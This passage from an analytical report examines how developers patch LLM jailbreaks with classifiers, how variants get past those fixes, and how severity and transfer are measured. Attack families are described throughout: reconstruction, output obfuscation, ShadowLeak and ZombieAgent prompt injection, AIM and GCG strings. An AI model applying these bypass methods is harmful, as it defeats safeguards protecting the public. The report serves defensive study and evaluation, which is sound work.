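The fixes in the previous section change how the model itself responds. Developers often change a classifier or filter around the model instead, mainly because this is faster. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) points out that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its refusals can lag months behind the latest jailbreaks. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) estimates that adjusting a classifier to close a vulnerability can often take one to ten days, while a new type of defense takes weeks to months.

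Another reason is that training the model on reported attacks may not work well enough. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tried this in preliminary experiments at Anthropic and turned to classifiers because the results did not generalize reliably, for instance from text to code. But a classifier added as a quick fix can also be too narrow, and it helps against variants only if it covers more than the reported attack.

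### Training a classifier from one example

RapidResponseBench, a 2024 benchmark from Peng and colleagues, measures how well a fix works when the developer has seen only a few successful examples of an attack. Its six attack strategies are PAIR, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key, many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and Cipher. The target models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each protected by Llama Guard 2, an input classifier from Meta. Newer models have replaced all of them, but developers still use the method that did best.

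The researchers built three sets of attacks, each from a different group of 100 harmful requests. The first set supplied the examples for the fix. The second used the same strategies on new requests, a test at scope level 2. The third used altered forms of those strategies, a test at level 3.

The most successful fix retrained the input classifier in four steps:

1. The developer observes one successful example of each strategy.
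2. A language model summarizes the strategy in the example and writes similar attacks for other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues made 1,000 attempts per strategy.
3. The developer fine-tunes the classifier on the observed and generated attacks, about 5,000 or 6,000 in total, and on an equal number of harmless queries from real users.
4. The developer sets the threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks an input, so that the system refuses the same share of queries as before.

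On average across the target models, this fix cut the attack success rate by 99.6% for known strategies and 93.6% for altered ones. The altered strategies therefore kept 6.4% of their earlier success rate, about 16 times the 0.4% that the known ones kept.

Training on generated attacks made the classifier much more effective. When the researchers instead trained a classifier on the single observed examples, repeated until the training set was just as large, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both test sets, compared with about 1.3% with the full number of generated attacks. Because the training sets were the same size, the improvement came from the variety of the attacks. Using a more capable model to write the attacks also helped, though less consistently. The training worked even though many of the generated attacks did not reproduce the strategy they were supposed to copy.

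Because of the last step, the classifier is unlikely to have caught more attacks just by blocking more of everything. However, refusals of separate harmless queries rose slightly after the fix.

### Text patterns and learned classifiers

Peng and colleagues compared the retrained classifier with four other fixes, all built from the same observed and generated attacks.

| Fix | How it works | Result |
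|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Fine-tunes Llama Guard 2 on the attacks | Lowest success rates on known and altered attacks |
| Text patterns | Blocks any input that matches one of many patterns | Strong on known attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
| Text similarity | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of each input | Also lost much of its effect on altered attacks |
| Examples for the classifier | Shows Llama Guard 2 the five most similar known attacks each time | Lost less on altered attacks |
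| Added reminder | Appends a short safety text to the user's prompt | Sometimes did better on altered attacks, gained little from generated ones |

The text patterns were regular expressions, which match sequences of characters and allow some variation. A language model wrote one for each attack and revised it up to five times, until it matched the attack without matching a set of harmless queries. With one example per strategy, these filters reduced the success of known attacks more than fifteenfold, so a developer who tested only at level 2 would have considered them a strong fix.

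This kind of filter tends to do well on a level 2 test, because the harmful request changes but the wording around it, which the filter matches, often stays much the same. An altered strategy changes that wording too, and the filter checks nothing else. A pattern filter is therefore similar to a software patch that blocks the path in the proof of concept. It can still be worth having, because it takes few resources and stops people who copy a published prompt.

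The retrained classifier, Llama Guard 2, had already learned to recognize harmful requests before the researchers fine-tuned it, whereas the pattern filters had no earlier training. Some of the classifier's better performance on altered attacks may come from that training. A new classifier trained from scratch on the same examples might therefore do worse, which is a reason to build a fix on an existing one.

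### Unfamiliar attacks and undetected ones

Peng and colleagues say they aim to block "whole classes of jailbreaks", but their benchmark covers attack families. The training examples included all six strategies, so none of the test attacks used a strategy that was entirely new to the classifier. The researchers also designed the altered strategies themselves, and some changes were modest. For example, the altered version of many-shot jailbreaking used a longer prompt.

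Nobody tested the retrained classifier against an attack adapted to it. The researchers acknowledge that attackers who know how the fix works may be able to exploit it, and an adaptive tester would try this. The harmless test queries were a general collection of requests to ChatGPT, so they would be a weak test of over-refusal on borderline subjects.

Piet and colleagues tested how well a classifier performs as attacks change over a longer period. Their dataset contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They trained the classifier on the first month of data and set it to block about one harmless prompt in 1,000. At first it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%.

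Retraining the classifier every week prevented most of this decline. People labeled only the first month of prompts. After that, the researchers retrained the classifier on its own labels for each new week's prompts. Over the whole period it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with about 4% for a version they never retrained. This worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually, so the classifier could still recognize most of the new ones. The dataset may make the task look easier than it is, since the researchers created about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by combining only 76 published templates with different harmful requests.

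The classifier retrained weekly was highly accurate on familiar attacks but did much worse on unfamiliar attack families. Piet and colleagues tested it on two automated attacks that did not appear in the dataset, GCG and AutoDAN. Among the prompts that produced harmful replies, it caught only 14% of those from GCG and 10% of those from AutoDAN. The study assumed that attackers did not know about the classifier or did not adapt to it, so these attackers were not trying to evade it.

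A developer also has to notice a new attack before training on it. Peng and colleagues assumed that someone could identify harmful replies after the model had sent them, perhaps with a check that is slower and uses more computation. Piet and colleagues built such a check. When a moderation tool flags a reply, their system replaces the harmful request in the user's prompt with ten others and counts how many kinds of harmful reply result. If it finds several kinds, the text around the request is probably a jailbreak.

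This check detected 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts. It also flagged 1% of harmless prompts, so the researchers suggest using it to alert staff rather than to retrain a classifier automatically. The check also depends on the moderation tool recognizing the first harmful reply, which an attack could prevent by getting the model to disguise its answer.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

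Sharma and colleagues started from the harm they wanted to prevent. Anthropic trained their Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples generated from written rules. The researchers translated and reworded those examples and combined them with known jailbreak techniques. One classifier read the user's input, and another read the model's output as it appeared and could stop a reply partway through. This is an attempt at a level 5 defense within a few subjects, mainly chemical and biological weapons.

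Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a model protected by a prototype classifier and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of its harmful questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. No submitted jailbreak got the model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, so this result doesn't show that a usable classifier would be equally hard to get around.

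The researchers then built a more practical version to block information about chemical weapons. It reduced the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to less than 5%. These attempts used techniques and text changes that the team had left out of the training examples. The classifier added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on Claude.ai and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions. The bounty participants had not attacked this version, so the human testing results and the low refusal rate come from different systems.

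Classifiers did worse in a later public challenge, described in Anthropic's safeguards report, than the prototype had. Of 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, four went on to answer all eight, each taking an estimated 33 hours or more. The classifiers Anthropic planned to release were smaller and had to block fewer harmless requests, and the company warned that they might be less robust.

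Anthropic deployed Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company said it would respond to newly discovered jailbreaks with the method from RapidResponseBench, generating similar attacks and training a classifier on them. It aimed to do so within days to weeks, and acknowledged that the method works less well on altered attacks. Anthropic said these protections did not aim to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few requests. It also said they covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not apply to someone who used a reported technique to ask about malware.

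### A weakness in the design

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups of attacks that got past the earlier system. Reconstruction attacks hide a harmful request by splitting it up within a longer input. Output obfuscation attacks disguise the reply, sometimes so well that a reader can understand it only by looking at the input. The earlier system used separate classifiers for the input and the output, so neither saw the full exchange. More training examples might not have solved this problem.

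Anthropic had partly anticipated this. Sharma and colleagues had trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, since they knew the output classifier could miss a coded reply. That addressed some ways to exploit the weakness but didn't remove it. To do that, Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the output together with the input. It needed no special training, because their usual input classifier worked well when they also showed it the output.

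In software terms, this change addressed the root cause. It should help against any attack that depends on separating the input from the output, including unreported ones, so it is a plausible level 4 fix. The researchers tested it by paying people to attack successive versions of the system. They counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever a single attack got the system to answer more than five of eight harmful questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

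| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Rate per 100,000 queries | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

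The two-stage system saves money by checking every exchange with a small classifier and sending only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activations. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines their scores.

The rates fall from top to bottom, but they rest on very few vulnerabilities. If the final system had been no better than the original, testers would have been expected to find about four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and by chance they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together are stronger evidence. Testers found eight vulnerabilities in them in about 993,000 queries, and would have found about 19 at the original rate. Both calculations treat the queries as independent, although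 one person may send thousands while developing a single attack. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and the payments for the later tests.

In the bounty program, no attack on the two-stage or final system answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. But experts working outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. The bounty had found none in 569,000 queries, so the result of an adaptive test depended heavily on who carried it out.

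Attacks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, using two attacks that split up the request and disguise the reply. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one attack and to 32% with the other. A classifier can therefore reduce the harm from variants it fails to block. The researchers warn against relying on this, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that others could lower the model's performance less.

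The final system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, much less than the 0.38 percentage points that the 2025 version added to the refusal rate. But most of that traffic has nothing to do with weapons, so the average could hide frequent refusals in biology or chemistry. The researchers found that the probe raised more false alarms than the separate classifiers on harmless scientific requests, but they did not report the final system's refusal rate on such requests.

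### The biology classifier of Claude Fable 5

The harm from false positives was much more visible when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026. The company was concerned that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, so it blocked almost all biology queries at launch. When the classifier blocked a request, the system passed it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5. Anthropic said it knew that blocking so broadly would frustrate legitimate users, but that it would let everyone else use Fable 5 weeks or months earlier.

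The launch classifier probably stopped many variants, but it did so by flagging harmless requests too. An attacker would have to hide the subject as well as the harmful purpose, but a student asking about cells would also get the weaker model.

On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced a more precise version of the classifier. Over several weeks, staff had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Users could now get Fable 5's help with questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, and health professionals could get more help with clinical tasks.

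That drop indicates how broad the launch version was. The new classifier still blocks harmful requests and those Anthropic considers dual-use, meaning the answer could be used for good or harm. If it blocks these as reliably as before, roughly 85% of the requests the launch version blocked were ones Anthropic is willing to let Fable 5 answer. Researchers in virology, toxicology and molecular design still get the weaker model for much of their work.

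Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally block harmful and dual-use research content. The announcement gives no attack success rate for either version, so readers can't tell whether variants became more effective. They might have, because an attack that the old classifier blocked just for mentioning biology could now resemble an allowed request. After a change like this, a developer should repeat its earlier jailbreak tests and measure false positives. The same applies to other classifiers with a deliberate safety margin, including the cybersecurity classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the bypass in June.

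### A deployed filter that a variant passed

Few public records cover both a filter fix and a variant that later got past it. One of the clearest involves ShadowLeak, a prompt injection attack that could make ChatGPT's research agent send a user's private data to an attacker. The security company Radware reported the attack to OpenAI in June 2025 and published its findings on September 18, about two weeks after OpenAI told it the problem was fixed (Radware, 2025).

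Radware then found a related attack, ZombieAgent, that got past the new protection. It reported the attack to OpenAI on September 26, only 23 days after OpenAI's notice of the first fix, and OpenAI released another fix 81 days later, on December 16. Radware (2026) says ZombieAgent built on techniques from ShadowLeak and exploited a flaw in the safeguards against prompt injection. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* also reports that it bypassed OpenAI's existing protections.

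OpenAI responded with a broader restriction. According to Particle.news' *Radware's 'ZombieAgent' Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, the agent can no longer open links from emails, except for some well-known ones. This restriction should cover more variants because it does not depend on a filter recognizing every malicious instruction, but it also prevents the agent from opening some harmless links.

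Most of what is public about this case comes from Radware, which sells security products. The case differs from a jailbreak because the user whose data is at risk is not the attacker. But it shows that a fix can stop a reported attack in a live product and still fail against a close variant within weeks. Radware found both attacks, which supports Stone's advice that vendors show a planned fix to the person who reported the flaw.

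## The Claude Fable 5 bypass of June 2026 and its fix

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered better than any other model and nearly all human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was available to the general public, with safeguards meant to block the most dangerous abilities. A serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore have given anyone abilities that Anthropic had reserved for organizations in Glasswing.

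Before Fable 5 was released, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak. Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic says they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

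Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The next day, the government told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter imposing export controls, which required Anthropic to get government approval before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening.

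On June 26, after two weeks of talks, the government let a group of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new safety classifier. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to actively look for and address security problems, contribute to standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious activity. None of these terms specifies how far beyond the reported technique the fix had to reach.

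### What the 99% figure covers

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" more than 99% of the time. The company added that when the technique does get through, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

This is a claim about scope level 1 or 2, depending on what Anthropic counted as a case. The figure covers level 1 if staff repeatedly sent the inputs from Amazon's report, and level 2 if they also used the technique on software that Amazon had not tried. Either way, it doesn't cover altered forms of the technique or other techniques that exploit the same weakness.

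The fix may block more than Anthropic claimed. Anthropic said the classifier targets the behavior in the report, and a classifier that recognizes a behavior can sometimes block it however the user phrases the request. This gives some reason to expect wider coverage, but Anthropic published no results on variants that would show it.

Anthropic also didn't publish the number of cases, how it judged them or how often the launch version had blocked the same technique. Readers need the launch version's block rate to calculate the relative reduction in failures, and the number of cases to judge how uncertain the reported rate is. For example, one failure in 200 independent attempts is a block rate of 99.5%, but the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 2.8%.

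Even a true failure rate of 0.5% would give an attacker up to a 39% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Anthropic partly addresses this by requiring 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate jailbreaks and shut down attacks. An account with dozens of blocked requests should be easier to notice than one with a single success.

The figure is even harder to interpret because when Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and produce the same demonstration. Someone who repeated Amazon's requests might therefore be blocked by Fable 5 and then get much the same help from Opus 4.8. The new classifier matters mainly for tasks that Fable 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't, and by Anthropic's account, Amazon's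 examples included none of those.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, provides outside support for the fix. It is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) attributes the words "extraordinarily strong" to CAISI, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't present them as a quotation.

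CAISI's verdict matters because its researchers don't work for Anthropic and could compare the two versions. But it applies equally to the old safeguards, which Amazon's technique had already bypassed, so it seems to be a judgment of the safeguards as a whole and doesn't show what the new classifier added. Anthropic's summary gives no success rates, number of hours or list of variants from CAISI's tests.

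Anthropic has since promised to share with government partners the safeguards it builds after significant jailbreaks. The partners can then test them independently, which resembles CNAS's proposal that agencies reproduce each attack and its variants. If the agencies publish results by scope level, outsiders will have much better evidence about the next fix than they have about this one.

### The safety margin as cover for unknown variants

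Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers have to distinguish between requests that are often very similar. In July 2026, Anthropic published a list, divided into four categories, of what the classifiers should and shouldn't block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic can restrict access to known legitimate users |
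| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities | Allow |

The safety margin is the set of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so an attacker who makes a harmful request look slightly safer should still fail. If a slightly risky request does get through, the attacker gains little.

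Anthropic uses the margin to sort jailbreaks into three types. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifiers would have blocked only as a precaution, or sometimes an ambiguous one. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behavior, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of them.

To illustrate the margin with invented numbers, suppose a classifier scores each request for risk from 0 to 100, and harmful requests score 80 or more. Disguising a request lowers its score by 20 points. If the classifier blocks scores of 80 and above, a harmful request that would have scored 85 scores 65 when disguised and gets through. If the classifier blocks scores of 50 and above, it still blocks that request. A disguised request that would have scored 60 does get through, but it wasn't very dangerous.

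In principle, this can cover variants that nobody has reported. The developer doesn't have to understand the disguise, as long as it doesn't change the score too much. The margin could help at level 5, whereas training on examples of one technique mainly helps against that technique and similar ones.

A good enough disguise can still get through. In the example, one that lowered the score by 40 points would get the harmful request past either version. Cunningham and colleagues found attacks against Anthropic's earlier classifiers that split up the request or disguised the reply, which could make a dangerous exchange look entirely ordinary. A margin helps much less against attacks like these, and testers can find out how much it helps only by trying them.

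A wide margin also makes more things count as jailbreaks. A classifier that blocked only scores of 80 and above would have let the request scoring 60 through without any disguise. With the wider margin, getting the same answer takes a bypass, which someone can report. This is essentially how Anthropic explains the Amazon case. Developers with wide margins can expect many reports of minor bypasses, and a simple count of reports would make their models look less safe than models that block less.

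On June 30, Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far minor, and said that nobody had found a universal one. We would expect this result if the safety margin worked. But the public had been able to use the model only from June 9 to June 12, so most of the evidence at that point came from invited testers.

### The cost in blocked coding work

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which the company wants Fable 5 to allow. It gave no over-refusal rate for either version, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement against Amazon's technique came from blocking more programming requests of every kind.

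The launch version already blocked many prompts. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI in June, reports that several independent organizations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or fell back to Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, its fallback rate was 100%. These results predate the new classifier, which made false alarms more common.

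After the model returned, some users complained that it restricted coding tasks more than before. Anthropic replied that some routine tasks would go to Opus 4.8 and that it would try to reduce this in the following weeks, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, also from DeepLearning.AI. The complaints don't show how often this happened, but they match the drawback the company had announced.

Anthropic kept a wide margin for Fable 5.1, a later version with stronger cybersecurity abilities. It still reported fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, though more than for Opus 5. A developer can apparently reduce false positives by improving the classifier while keeping a wide margin. However, the comparison may make Fable 5.1 look better than it is, because Anthropic defines a false positive here as a blocked use that the classifier isn't intended to block, so harmless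 requests that it is intended to block might not count.

### Whether there was anything to fix

Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor mostly by comparing the model with others. Several other models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic named in its exploit test, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. In its June 12 statement, the company described the vulnerabilities it had seen as few, simple and already known. It argued that a general standard of recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers.

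The comparison is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence about the technique itself. If the test software contains only simple vulnerabilities, a weak model and a strong one may both find them all, and testing on that software wouldn't reveal what the strong model would find in harder software. Anthropic said that the technique "did not expose" any ability unique to Mythos, but the government also had reason to ask whether the technique could expose one.

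The code demonstrating an exploit is also hard to place in Anthropic's categories. The company called the behavior in the report routine defensive work, but its July list puts exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5 should block. Defenders write such code too, since running a proof of concept is usually the first way they test a patch. The same code can therefore belong to either category, depending on who wants it and how much it adds to what other tools provide.

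David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's side in a June 13 post, which Tom's Hardware recounts in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, and pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks thought the problem "should be easily resolved".

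Sources disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said Anthropic's first position was that "this is not a real issue". IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior White House official told Politico the administration had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. But in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company said that the first call contained no details, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Most of these sources are anonymous, and all have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic could also have disputed the severity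 of the bypass without refusing to act, and officials might have taken that as a refusal.

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a designer of several early bug bounty programs, denied that there had been a jailbreak. Anthropic had asked her to review Amazon's report. In an Atlantic article reproduced by Willison (2026), she said that Anthropic wasn't paying her and that the reported behavior was "the model working as intended". In her post *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (2026), she wrote that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. Kahn (2026) explains the opposing argument in Fortune, which is that attackers can also use a model's ability to find vulnerabilities.

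About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to Kahn, they argued that other available models could review software in much the same way. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report, and that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had. The letter is therefore good evidence of what many experts thought about the controls, but it adds little independent evidence about the bypass.

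Much of the disagreement about whether Anthropic could fix the problem comes from different meanings of "fix". Moussouris meant removing an ability that defenders need. Sacks' confidence makes more sense if he meant stopping the reported technique. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that other officials insisted on guardrails nobody could bypass, which is a level 5 demand with no exceptions. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently meet it, and many security experts agree.

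The outcome supports part of what each side said. Anthropic found a way to block the reported technique within three weeks, so a narrow fix was possible. The fix also made the model less useful for ordinary programming, as Moussouris had warned. Nothing Anthropic has published suggests that the new classifier meets the demand for a model that nobody can jailbreak.

### The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

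The dispute lasted as long as it did partly because the two sides had no agreed way to measure how severe a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can do the same | Expert-level output with severe consequences if misused |
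| Breadth of capability gain | How many distinct targets, tasks or attack types the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or kept confidential | Already public |

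The sum of the scores determines one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives a public prompt that disables safety behavior across many offensive tasks as an example of CJS-4, and getting a model to produce an attack found in common tutorials as an example of CJS-0.

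A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. The gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it before then would have been serious. Today the same output would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner can detect the flaw.

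On this scale, most of the dispute over the Amazon case would be about capability gain. Anthropic says the technique gave attackers nothing beyond what weaker models offer, which would place it at CJS-0. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, which would make the capability gain high and probably the breadth too. Testing the technique on vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 could find would help settle the question, although the results might be too sensitive to publish.

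Assessors can raise the level that the sum gives but can't lower it. They might raise it because the jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability and so has no near-term mitigation, because a single output is dangerous enough to require a response, or because the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another. The mitigation rule makes sense because attackers have longer to use a jailbreak that the developer can't stop. It might also apply to the kind of behavior Moussouris described, if that behavior gave attackers something new.

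This rule is the closest the scale comes to grading a fix. It depends on whether a fix is likely to exist soon, but not on whether the fix works on variants. Suppose two developers each receive a report of the same CJS-3 jailbreak. One blocks the exact wording, and the other stops every known variant without increasing refusals of harmless requests. The original jailbreak has the same rating in both cases.

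The scale could still help with a retest if testers rated the worst variant that survives the fix. If a developer showed that this variant rates CJS-1, after a report rated CJS-3, readers would learn something about what remains. They would also need to know how hard the testers had looked, because testers can't rate a variant they haven't found.

Anthropic later reported that it had not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. "Critical" is the top level of the draft scale, so this statement does not rule out jailbreaks rated high, medium or low. A public claim of a bypass could therefore be true without contradicting Anthropic's statement.

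## Whether jailbreaks survive model updates

Developers keep changing their models after a fix. Anthropic introduced Fable 5.1 in September 2026, two months after Fable 5 returned with its new classifier. An update can bring back an old weakness, as later code changes did with the WebKit flaw, and it can also block attacks that the developer wasn't trying to stop.

Researchers often ask whether jailbreaks "transfer", but they use the word in three senses. It can mean that an old prompt still works on the new version, which a tester can check by sending the same text again. It can mean that an old attack family still works, which a tester can check only by writing new prompts with the same technique. It can also mean that an attack found on one model works on a different model, perhaps from another company. The answers can differ, since a new version may block every old prompt while new prompts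 that use the same technique are just as effective as before.

### Early comparisons of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The first comparisons date from 2023, when OpenAI offered several date-stamped versions of the same models. Those models are long obsolete, but researchers could test old and new versions side by side, which is often impossible now.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, sent 100 sensitive questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They asked each question on its own and then inside AIM, the most popular jailbreak on a public sharing site. With AIM, GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 100% in March and 96% in June. OpenAI had updated both models over the same three months, but AIM lost most of its effect only on GPT-4.

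GPT-4's improvement may not have come from a fix for jailbreaks. Between March and June it also became much worse at following harmless formatting instructions, and the share of opinion-survey questions it answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. AIM asks the model to play a character. A model that follows instructions less closely, or declines more questions of every kind, would resist AIM better even if nobody had trained it to.

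*Do Anything Now* (Shen et al., 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people were sharing online. It tested 55 of them, from the eleven largest groups, on three versions of GPT-3.5, using 390 questions that OpenAI's policy barred the model from answering. The prompts succeeded on 68.5% of attempts with the March version, 67.1% with the June version and 10.3% with the November version.

The November version answered the plain questions as often as before, about 41% of the time, even though it looks like a great improvement. Many of these questions asked for things like legal or financial advice, which earlier versions had also given freely. The model also refused harmless questions, such as a simple sum, when the researchers put them inside the prompts that had stopped working. They suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. It seems to have detected the old prompts rather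 than the harm in the questions.

As expected, this safeguard was weaker against altered prompts. Automatic rewording raised the average success rate from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, and the best prompt's rate from 48% to as much as 86%. Less popular prompts were also more likely to keep working. Of 129 prompts that the researchers sampled from smaller groups, three still worked on more than 80% of attempts in November.

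In *All in How You Ask for It* (2024), the success rate of a set of old hand-written jailbreaks fell from 77.2% to 66.1% and then 51.3% across the same three versions. An automated method that wrote new prompts for each version stayed above 80%. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) repeated its tests every two weeks and found a similar pattern. On GPT-3.5, every attack became less effective except PAIR, which also writes new prompts for its target.

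Hand-written prompts succeeded against the November version 51% of the time in one study and 10% in the other. The studies used different prompts and questions, so neither figure is a general survival rate for old jailbreaks.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared two different models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the later GPT-4o. They tested strings that other researchers had found by attacking an open model, Vicuna, with an automated search called GCG. The strings succeeded for 47% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1% on GPT-4o. A newer attack, rewording requests in the past tense, succeeded for 47% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% on GPT-4o, according to the same judge.

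Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that developers can patch known attacks in later models and still leave them open to new ones. This is plausible, but nobody searched for new strings against GPT-4o, so the 1% figure applies only to old strings, not to GCG attacks in general. There may not have been a patch either. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, so strings that worked on Vicuna may have worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo because the two models were alike, and may have failed on GPT-4o because it was less like Vicuna.

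### Transfer between models

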